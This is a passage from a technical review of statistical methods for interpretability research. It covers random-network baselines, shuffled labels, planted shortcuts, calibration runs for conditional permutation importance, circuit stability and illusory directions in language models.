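CUTTIE's real application was a network with five convolutional layers that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. The outcome was the difference in accessibility between cell types, so a unit with the same importance in every cell type would not count as informative. Each layer had a cutoff of 0.005 at the top of its tree, for a total FWER of at most 2.5% across the five layers, and 112 of the 352 units passed. CUTTIE tested only relevance scores, so this result doesn't show which units encode information that the network ignores.

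If the p-values are valid, there is at most a 2.5% chance that the list contains any false discoveries, which is a much stronger guarantee than an FDR of 10%. The guarantee depends on how well the regressions behind the generalised covariance measure fit, and on how the test sequences were chosen. The sequences came from chromosomes that were not used to fit the weights, but the developers had used the same chromosomes to choose which saved version of the network to keep. The test data were therefore not fully independent of the network, although choosing among a few versions probably matters much less than training on the data would. The sequences were also the 1,500 most specific to each cell type, so the result applies to this selected set, not the genome in general.

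Many of the selected units responded to DNA patterns that resemble known binding sites for proteins active in the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. The network was given no information about these binding sites, so the match independently supports the selection. The 2.5% error rate applies only to selecting the units, not to matching patterns to proteins.

CPI could supply the p-values for such a tree, with the frozen network as the predictor and a joint replacement for each cluster. The FWER guarantee would still hold, but CUTTIE's top-down search could miss useful features. Under conditional independence, a cluster that contains an informative unit is always informative, but its CPI can be zero or negative if harmful units cancel or outweigh the benefit of useful ones. The search will usually stop at such a cluster and never reach the useful units inside it. A two-sided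 test would help when the harm clearly exceeds the benefit, but not when the two are about equal.

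## Trial runs on networks where the answer is known

The error rates in the last two sections hold only if the replacement values are accurate and researchers did not use the test data to choose the features. Researchers can check each condition separately, and they can also try the whole procedure on a case where they already know the answer, as *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* does with simulated DNA.

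A trial's design determines which null hypothesis is true, and the researcher has to know this to interpret the result. The table covers four common trials, assuming exact replacement.

| Trial | Fitted-probe null | Output null | Frozen-network null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Often false | False | True in some networks, false in others |
| Shuffled labels | True | Unaffected | True |
| Random direction in a trained network | Often false | False | Often false |
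| Network trained without a planted shortcut | Often false | Roughly true | Roughly true |

### Random weights

In the fitted-probe design, a significant result on a network with random weights is usually correct, because the network still receives the text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Even if the embeddings are random, "terrible" gets a different one from "pleased". Random layers mix the embeddings without erasing all the differences, so a probe can learn which activations go with negative reviews. The layer therefore encodes information about sentiment, and rejecting the null hypothesis is correct. The result doesn't show that the network has learned to compute sentiment, since a network with random weights has learned nothing.

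The output of a random network also depends on nearly every feature in its layers, so tests in the output design will correctly show that the network uses those features. In the frozen-network design, the CPI in the linear case is 2βwv, and random weights make w equally likely to be positive or negative, so an informative feature has a positive CPI in about half of random networks. With enough data, a valid test will reject in about half of the networks rather than in 5% of them.

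*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with trained and random weights. They had a language model explain each latent, then measured how well the explanation identified the tokens that activate it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was wider in Pythia-70M, the model that Enkhbayar studied. They also note that a measure based on the model's own loss makes sense only for the trained version, since a random network predicts very badly whatever its activations are.

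One of their controls keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random embedding every time it appears, and scores fell to near chance. For a fitted probe, this control comes much closer to making the null hypothesis true than random weights do, because the activations no longer depend on the words. They may still depend on the length of the text, so a label correlated with length could remain predictable.

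Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens. A label that depends on combinations of words, such as the sentiment of "not bad", should therefore separate trained from random networks better than a label that can be predicted from single words.

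### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper's own example is the random language model from the previous section, a version of BERT, run on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Averaging the activations over each sentence gives one list of numbers per layer, and some principal components of these lists correlate with sentiment. According to the paper, these correlations probably would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not fitted to.

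The paper proposes comparing the trained network with B random ones instead of with chance. The researcher applies the same method to all of them and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. With 100 networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained one. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

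In a larger experiment with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that training added nothing. For labelling parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

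A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M encodes the latitude and longitude of places. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and after passing through random layers, the activations still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, a small but highly significant improvement that reached about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. Most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

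To use this p-value with CPI, each random network needs its own probe, direction and model for the replacement values, because a direction copied from the trained network has no particular meaning under other weights. Random layers may also be more or less redundant than trained ones, which changes the CPI given the rest of the layer, so it helps to report the remaining variance v for each network.

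The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure in interpretability research:

- *Estimation error*: results vary with the sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher didn't correct for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: the quantity that the researcher measured is not the one that the claim is about.

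The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, but mismatch is the one that random networks expose best. In the random BERT example, the uncorrected correlations are estimation error, and treating the probe's accuracy as evidence of computation is a mismatch. More data and stricter corrections reduce estimation error but not mismatch. A larger sample would make the probe's result on the random network more statistically significant, but the claim that the network computes sentiment would still be wrong.

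### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels among the examples makes them independent of every activation, so no feature is informative in either the fitted-probe or the frozen-network design. The researcher should shuffle before searching for features, not just before the final test. Then, if the search mistakenly uses the test labels, its features will pass far too often and reveal the leak. When a label applies to a whole document, the researcher should shuffle labels between documents, so that all examples from one document still share a label.

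This trial is much worse at exposing bad replacements, because it also breaks the link between the outcome and the reduced set. For example, the earlier network predicts from x_R but adds the useless term 0.5 · (x_S − 0.9·x_R). If the outcome is x_R plus noise, replacing x_S with its value from another example raises the expected loss by 0.405 with the real labels, a false positive. With shuffled labels, the expected loss changes only by the change in the output's variance, which falls from 1.0475 with the real x_S to 0.5525 with the replacement, a difference of −0.495. A one-sided test would almost never reject, so the bad replacement would pass.

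Shuffled labels can also hide a bad replacement when the researcher fits a probe. A probe trained on shuffled labels has weights that are all close to zero, so even a terrible replacement barely changes its predictions. The control from the section on replacement would expose the error, because it draws artificial labels from a model of the outcome given the reduced set and so preserves the link between the two.

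### Random directions

A random direction is a poor example of a feature that doesn't matter, because it nearly always overlaps slightly with directions that do. Suppose a layer has 128 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1. The outcome is the value along one direction plus noise with a variance of 1, and the network predicts it as well as possible. That direction has a CPI of 2. A random direction's squared cosine with it averages 1/128, so its CPI averages 2/128, or about 0.016. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with about 1,600 examples, so rejections for random directions don't show that the test is faulty.

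Random directions are better used to judge the size of an effect. If the target direction has a higher CPI than all 999 random directions, the formula for random networks gives a p-value of 0.001. The null hypothesis is then that the target is no more special than a random direction.

The comparison is fair only if activations vary as much along the random directions as along the target. Even when every direction has length 1, replacing a value that varies more changes the network's input more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) draws random directions in two ways. One treats all directions equally, and the other uses a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favours directions along which activations vary widely. For CPI given the rest of the layer, the random directions need to match the target's remaining variance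 v, because a direction with a large total variance can still have a tiny v.

Korznikov and colleagues used such directions to test SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In other versions, they kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting values or fixed the encoder's weights instead. These baselines scored 0.69 at predicting concepts from a few latents, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 at making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs.

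These latents may well be informative even though their directions are random, because part of each SAE still learned from the activations. The network may also depend on the quantity such a latent measures, so a CPI test could correctly reject the null hypothesis for it. But that result wouldn't show that the SAE had found one of the network's own features. Running the same test on latents from an SAE with a frozen decoder would show how much difference it makes to train the directions.

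Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were active much more often than others, three of the four kinds of SAE they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mainly the most active ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the true features, and a significant CPI for a latent doesn't show that it matches one either.

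### Planting a shortcut

The trials so far mostly concern null hypotheses that should be true. Researchers also need a case where they know the network uses a feature, and one way to create one is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Rane and colleagues did this by inserting a microscope lens into 10 to 90% of the melanoma images in nine copies of a skin cancer dataset. They trained an image classifier, VGG-16, on each copy and a tenth classifier on images without the lens.

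As the lens became more common in training, classifiers relied on it more. Removing it from the test images lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the classifier with the weakest shortcut and 7.0 points for the one with the strongest. ICON's estimate of the lens's share of importance in the final output rose from about 0 to 43%, so the method responds to the strength of a real shortcut.

Comparing the clean classifier with one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images shows why decodability is weak evidence of use. According to ICON, the early layers of both classifiers encode the lens, because it is visible in the test images. The clean classifier filters it out starting four layers before the output, while the other keeps it through to the output. A probe on an early layer could therefore detect the lens equally well in a classifier that uses it and in one that does not.

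Even probes on late layers can mislead, as they did when they raised false alarms for the clean classifier (see the section on the reduced set). Rane and colleagues repeated that check with a timestamp that no classifier had seen in training. They added it to a growing share of the test images that contained the lens. The linear probe's score for the timestamp rose with the correlation between timestamp and lens, while ICON's score stayed below 1%.

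The true importance of an unseen artifact is only assumed to be zero. A lens changes the pixels, so a classifier that has never seen one may still react to it. An output-design test could therefore be correct to reject the null hypothesis for the clean classifier. Researchers should measure this reaction before they count such a rejection as an error.

The same classifiers would make good trial cases for CPI, because changing the test images changes the correct answer. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate the lens with melanoma, and the target feature is the lens direction in a late layer. The output design should give a positive CPI on any test set that includes images with the lens. The frozen-network CPI should distinguish helpful, irrelevant and harmful use. It should be positive if the lens predicts melanoma in the test images, zero if the lens is unrelated to the diagnosis,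 and negative if the lens appears mainly on harmless moles.

Rane and colleagues also checked a suspected shortcut that they had not planted. A network that classified people as binge drinkers from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, although the retrained network is not the one ICON analyzed.

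### Concepts with known importance

Their simulation has 15 relevant and 85 irrelevant concepts and provides a more detailed ground truth. A program draws the images from the concepts, so the true importance of each concept is the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing that concept in the program.

Rane and colleagues scored each method by its total variation distance from the answer key, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement. ICON's average error was 0.34 in one hidden layer and 0.22 in the next, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. An error of 0.34 means that ICON assigned about a third of the importance in that layer to the wrong concepts. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with 0.14 against 0.15.

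Sixty of the irrelevant concepts are correlated with concepts that do affect the images, so a probe can predict those sixty from the activations. Being able to decode a concept therefore doesn't show that it influenced the activations, let alone that the network uses it to produce its output.

The answer key marks a concept as important if it shapes a layer, whether or not it improves the network's predictions. Of the 15 concepts that affect the images, 13 have no effect on the outcome. A frozen-network CPI of zero for one of these 13 would be correct even if the key marks that concept as important.

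Three other concepts affect the outcome but not the images, and they show how the choice of reduced set can mislead. They are independent of the activations overall, but not among examples with the same outcome. If one of these concepts explains why an example has a positive outcome, the visible causes are less likely to be present. A test that holds the outcome fixed would therefore correctly reject independence between such a concept and the activations, even though the concept never reached the network.

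### Predicting age from brain scans

In Rane and colleagues' last application, the concepts the network uses are not known in advance. The network predicted people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. Leaving out age itself, they selected the five concepts that ICON ranked highest and the five that linear probes ranked highest. Two concepts were on both lists, so there were eight in all. For each one, they used the generalised covariance measure to test whether the network's prediction was independent of the concept, given the person's true age and the other seven concepts.

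The test supported three of the eight, which were also ICON's top three: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. It did not support employment status, sex or household income, the three that only the probes ranked highly. The probes ranked employment status highest, presumably because it is closely related to age. If a network predicts age well, a probe can use its activations to predict anything closely related to age.

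The comparison favours ICON somewhat, because ICON and the test both measure what a concept adds beyond the others, and the test reused participants from the data that produced the rankings. Selection is unlikely to explain the strongest results, which had p-values below 0.001 in all five versions of the network. But blood pressure, which was on both lists, only just missed the cutoff of 0.00625, with a p-value of 0.0065.

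The three supported concepts also may not be shortcuts. Together they account for less than 1% of the variance in the predictions. Drinking may change the brain in ways that make it look older, in which case the prediction would depend on alcohol use even if the network contained no feature for it. The test shows that the prediction is associated with the concept given the other variables. This is better evidence that the network uses the concept than decodability is, but weaker evidence than the result of changing an internal feature.

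### A calibration run for CPI

Unlike these trials, a calibration run directly measures how often CPI gives false alarms on the network, layer and text that a researcher wants to study.

*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) suggests some quicker checks to do first. Swapping features with their knockoffs should leave the covariances unchanged, and an example's nearest neighbours should be as likely to come from the swapped data as from the original. The paper uses these checks to grade approximate knockoffs, since exact ones may be unattainable, but the grades can't be converted into a false alarm rate.

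For the calibration run itself, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Choose 100 target features similar to those in the planned study. Replacing them should change the network's loss, because features that the network ignores can never cause a false alarm and would make the procedure look safer than it is.
2. For each feature, draw artificial labels from a model of the outcome given the reduced set, as in the control described earlier. The model needn't be perfect, but it should be realistic enough to make the trial as hard as the real test.
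3. Run the complete test on ten separate batches of documents per feature, with as many documents in each batch as in the planned study.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 tests reject at the 5% level.

If each batch has 400 documents, this takes 400,000 documents, but nobody has to label them. Separate batches keep the tests independent, so the number of rejections from a valid test follows a binomial distribution. The table gives the highest number of rejections a researcher should accept, set so that a valid test exceeds each limit less than 5% of the time.

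| Tests | Expected rejections | Highest acceptable number | Chance of detecting a true rate of 7.5% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 (9.0%) | 22% | 55% |
| 400 | 20 | 28 (7.0%) | 60% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 62 (6.2%) | 94% | over 99% |

One thousand tests are enough to catch a serious problem, so the 10,000 repetitions that Watson and Wright used aren't necessary. One hundred tests are too few, since they would miss a doubled error rate almost half the time.

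The average rejection rate can be acceptable even when the test rejects a few features too often. A valid test has about a 0.1% chance of rejecting a given feature in four or more of its ten batches, so even one such feature among 100 is a reason to inspect its replacement values.

Batch size matters because bias from a poor replacement becomes easier to detect as the sample grows. Suppose a slightly wrong replacement shifts the average t-statistic from 0 to 0.5 with 400 documents, which gives a false alarm rate of about 13%. With 1,600 documents, the shift is 1 and the rate is 26%. A procedure that passes calibration at one sample size may therefore fail at a larger one.

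Stricter cutoffs also need their own check. With the same shift of 0.5, a test at the 0.0025 level, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for 20 features, rejects about 1% of the time. That is four times the intended rate, compared with 2.5 times at the 5% level. Since 1,000 valid tests should produce only two or three p-values below 0.0025, checking this cutoff takes closer to 10,000 tests.

The non-significant p-values are also worth checking, because too many near 1 would reveal a replacement that biases the loss differences downwards. A count of rejections would miss this bias. Simnacher and colleagues checked several other conditional independence tests by comparing all their p-values with a uniform distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 p-values, a valid t-test should produce a gap above 0.043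 only about 5% of the time.

Finally, the researcher should check that the test can find a real effect, since replacements identical to the original values would never cause a false alarm but would also hide any real effect. This requires a second set of artificial labels that also depend on the target feature, in the same direction as the network uses it. If the effect is large enough that the test should detect it 80% of the time, about 80 out of 100 tests should reject, with a standard error of 4. A count of 60 would suggest that the replacements are too similar to the real values, or that the loss differences vary more than the researcher assumed when choosing the sample size.

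## What a result says about the network's mechanism

If a sentiment direction passes the test, and the procedure has already passed a calibration run on the same network, the conclusions a researcher can draw depend on the design.

A fitted probe shows only what the layer encodes beyond the reduced set, so deleting all the later layers would not change its result. The output design shows that the network uses the direction, and the frozen-network design shows that this use lowers the loss on average.

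The output and frozen-network designs support causal conclusions, which is unusual for a test of conditional independence. In most data, an unmeasured third variable could explain a dependence between two others. In these designs, the researcher replaces the feature's value with a random draw, keeps the rest of the layer the same and recomputes everything downstream. A frozen-network CPI is therefore the average result of a randomised experiment on the network. This holds even when the replacement is flawed, but the effect then no longer measures only the information that the feature adds.

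A positive frozen-network result shows that one coordinate has a causal effect on the loss for one data distribution and one reduced set. It leaves open which later components produce the effect, whether the direction represents the concept in its label, whether other directions would have a similar effect, and whether the effect occurs on other data.

### Which later components carry the effect

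CPI depends on the later layers only through the function they compute. If two networks have different later layers that always turn the same activations into the same output, every feature has the same CPI in both.

Suppose that Y = h + noise, where h has variance 1 and is independent of the other features. One network has a single later component that reads h, with weight 0.4, and another has two, with weights 1 and −0.6. The total weight is 0.4 in both networks, so h has the same frozen-network CPI, 0.8. If the second component's weight were −1, the CPI would be zero in the frozen-network and output designs, even though two components read h.

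Real networks do contain components that oppose each other like this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experiment changed these neurons' activations by a graded dose λ. A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite version. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction r contributed to the correct verdict. Of the 81 they tested, 68 had a contribution that clearly depended on the dose, roughly along a straight line:

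E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r was negative for 52 of the 68. Many of these *counterweights* push against the correct verdict in the unmodified network, and they push less as the original signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere in the network. They claim a linear relationship only for doses between −1 and 1.

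Interpretability researchers usually describe such compensation as self-repair, in which other components take over after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the counterweights were already active, and that ablation only removes what was offsetting them.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, take the more common view that some components are dormant backups. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) help write the correct name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual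 effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does.

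The two accounts have different implications for CPI. If the researcher draws the replacement from its exact distribution given everything else in the layer, including the other tokens, the altered activations have the same overall distribution as real ones. A backup that never acts on real text would then stay inactive, while a counterweight would respond as it normally does. Zeroing a component can trigger both. Ahmad and colleagues similarly point out that replacing an activation with zero, its mean or its value from another prompt disturbs the network by different amounts, so the amount of compensation depends on the replacement.

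*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a behaviour overdetermined when several pathways are each sufficient to produce it. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. Underspecification is mainly a problem for probes, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed reduces it. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

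### How stable circuits are

A researcher might look for the components that carry an effect by searching for a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether such searches give consistent results. They applied a family of popular search methods, which use gradients to approximate the effect of each connection, to three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

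They repeated each search on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561. It was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). Resampling with replacement leaves out more than a third of the original examples on average, which may explain part of the difference. Changing the method's settings sometimes had a much larger effect. On a task about completing a range of years, one variant's circuit had only 0.086 overlap with the median circuit.

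Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and they conclude that a component's effect is not a fixed property. Averaged over 100 independent inputs, however, an effect that varies this much has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The circuits' instability therefore probably comes more from the gradient approximation, whose standard deviation often exceeded its mean, and from cutoffs that turn small differences in score into the presence or absence of a connection. A CPI estimate for a single feature fixed in advance involves neither, but following it up with a circuit search would introduce both, so the researcher should repeat the search on resampled data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling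 a circuit stable.

### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

A direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The first unit contains x but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is always zero. Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and replace its value with the value from another input x′. The hidden units become

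((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The network behaves exactly as if someone had changed the signal in h₃. In fact, the replacement used the variation in the disconnected unit to push the dormant unit away from zero.

CPI avoids this illusion if the reduced set is the rest of the layer. Without its component along u, the layer is (x/2, −x/2, x), which determines x, so the only possible replacement is the original value and the CPI is zero. More generally, an exact draw given the rest of the layer never changes a unit that is constant in real data. But h₃, the direction the network uses, also has a CPI of zero, because h₁ is a copy of it. If the researcher instead holds nothing fixed and draws x′ at random, both directions have a CPI of 2 under squared error when x has a variance of 1 and is the outcome. In this network, CPI therefore doesn't distinguish h₃ from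 the illusory direction with either reduced set.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that gave the best swapping results for sentiment, to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. In the hidden units of one MLP layer, which processes each token separately, swapping the value along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Swapping all 3,072 hidden units increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer have no effect on the layer's output. After they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, swapping the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%. If the network used the direction, removing that part should have made little difference.

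Researchers dispute whether such a direction counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their three-unit network, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes, and a rotation makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that this defence is implausible for real networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

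### Learned directions that outdo the whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz asked how often a learned direction changes the output more than the complete activations at the same site do. To explain such cases, they calculated that if a change in the activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts.

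One study compared DAS with copying in the complete activations at 18,221 sites in six small language models, where each site is a region of the sentence at one layer. The direction DAS learned had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though copying in the complete activations had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with another region. Most of these effects were small.

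The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", a sentence like those Tigges and colleagues used. Each effect is a multiple of the change from replacing the whole input with one of the opposite sentiment.

| Site | Learned direction | Complete activations | Learned direction with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
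| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Final state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Freezing attention keeps later tokens attending to earlier ones exactly as they did in the original run. At "cherished", this removes almost all of the excess, so the learned direction mostly works by making the last word attend more to the verb. The excess at the final state must have another source, because that state comes after all the attention layers.

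This matters for any CPI test of a direction found by maximising an effect. Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem, because the excess is a real property of the direction and reappears on new examples. On held-out prompts about cities and similar entities, the learned direction's effect still exceeded that of changing the whole input in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the complete activations, its effect matched closely, so the size of the effect mostly reflected the training objective.

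However, a direction can have a larger effect than the complete activations without being an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also studied a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, and considered it highly faithful to the network's computation. Swapping it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for swapping the whole residual stream. An effect no larger than that of the complete activations doesn't prove faithfulness either, since the illusory direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the complete activations.

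### Whether the effect is specific to the concept

A direction can lower the loss without representing the concept in its label. A direction fitted to sentiment labels might instead track how formal a review is, or the fitting procedure might produce directions that affect the output regardless of the labels it is given.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested for the second problem. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then explained their answers, and the study tested whether these explanations draw on the network's representation of the hint.

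In Llama-3.2-3B, a linear model could recover almost perfectly which option the hint had named (R² = 0.95). Erasing the corresponding direction shifted the next-token probabilities in the explanation by 0.28% as much as changing the hint did. This effect was tiny but significant, and clearly larger than that of a random direction with matching covariance. However, directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of this effect. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval for this share had to be below 50%, a limit set in advance. The result therefore failed, although it would have passed if the random direction had been the only control.

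Eftekharizadeh also checked the sizes of the edits, which can differ even between directions of the same length. In the failed test, the scrambled and real directions produced edits of similar size. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, but in that version the real direction's typical edit was about 3 times as large as the scrambled direction's and about 12 times as large as the random one's. The apparent specificity may therefore reflect the size of the edit.

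The same control works for CPI. The researcher fits extra directions to scrambled sentiment labels, builds a separate replacement model for each, and tests every direction against the real outcome. With exact conditional draws, the average squared edit along a direction is 2v, where v is the remaining variance. Dividing the CPI by this average therefore leaves βw in the linear case, which allows a fairer comparison between directions that vary by different amounts.

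Even if the real direction stands out, it may represent something correlated with the label. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, changing the hint while keeping the answer fixed also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer, so no result could show whether the hint or the agreement mattered. Adding the alternative concepts to the reduced set helps, but researchers can add only the alternatives they have thought of.

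### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions that justify each causal claim, as economists do. They want every paper to specify in the abstract whether its main claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. It should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

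An audit of 30 papers found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which could not have contained such a section. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found none, but it had only one coder and did not choose the papers at random. Regardless of these counts, a large effect after an intervention doesn't show which explanation of the effect is right, as the illusory direction in GPT-2 small demonstrates.

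For the earlier sentiment example, with 400 independent film reviews, a statement of this kind could begin as follows:

> On film reviews, replacing the value along u with a random draw, conditional on the rest of the layer and the surrounding tokens, raises the network's cross-entropy by an estimated 0.012 on average, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.004. This is a causal claim, identified by a randomised intervention on a frozen network.

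It would then list the assumptions.

| Assumption | How to check it | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement has the real value's distribution, given the reduced set | Try to tell real activations from altered ones, and do a calibration run | The intervention still raises the loss, but perhaps not because information is missing |
| Nobody used the test reviews to choose u, the layer or the reduced set | Keep a record of which reviews each step used | The 5% error rate no longer applies |
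| The reviews are independent | Use one example per review and remove duplicates | The p-value is probably too small |
| The test reviews are typical of film reviews | Repeat the test on reviews from another source | The claim covers only the original source |

None of these assumptions is about sentiment, so to claim that the network uses its representation of sentiment, the researcher must also assume that u represents sentiment rather than something correlated with it. To claim that a particular attention head carries the effect, the researcher must assume that no other component does, or test the alternatives.

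### When prediction and control are enough

Some researchers would object that they don't need to know the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticizes current methods but takes the pragmatic position that an explanation is a model useful for prediction and control. Lin and Liu discuss the view that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They reply that their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so engineers can avoid them by describing what they did.

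A method can control a network's output without identifying the components that normally produce it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained an autoencoder to separate toxicity from everything else in the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, then used it to shift the activations towards "not toxic". At a medium strength, the average toxicity score of the model's continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.037, while perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 4.77. These numbers are enough to judge the method if the only goal is less toxic text.

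The same reasoning justifies using a frozen-network CPI to predict how the loss will change when someone replaces a feature's value on similar data, but it doesn't justify every practical use. Suppose someone monitors the three-unit network by reading the value along the illusory direction. The monitor works as long as h₁ and h₃ both contain x. If further training changes h₁, which the network ignores, the monitor could fail even though the network behaves the same. Uses that depend on the network staying the same in new conditions therefore require more knowledge of the mechanism than changing the output once does.

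### Reading a non-significant result

A non-significant result is not evidence that the network ignores a feature. The simplest alternative is that the test had too few examples.

Simai and colleagues also used their autoencoder to remove information about race, inferred from dialect, from BERT's representations of tweets. They then tested whether the new representations were independent of the race labels with a permutation test based on HSIC, a general measure of dependence. They ran the test at the 5% level on 20 separate samples of each size. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence on two tasks.

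| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, both tasks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After erasure, mention task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| After erasure, sentiment task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

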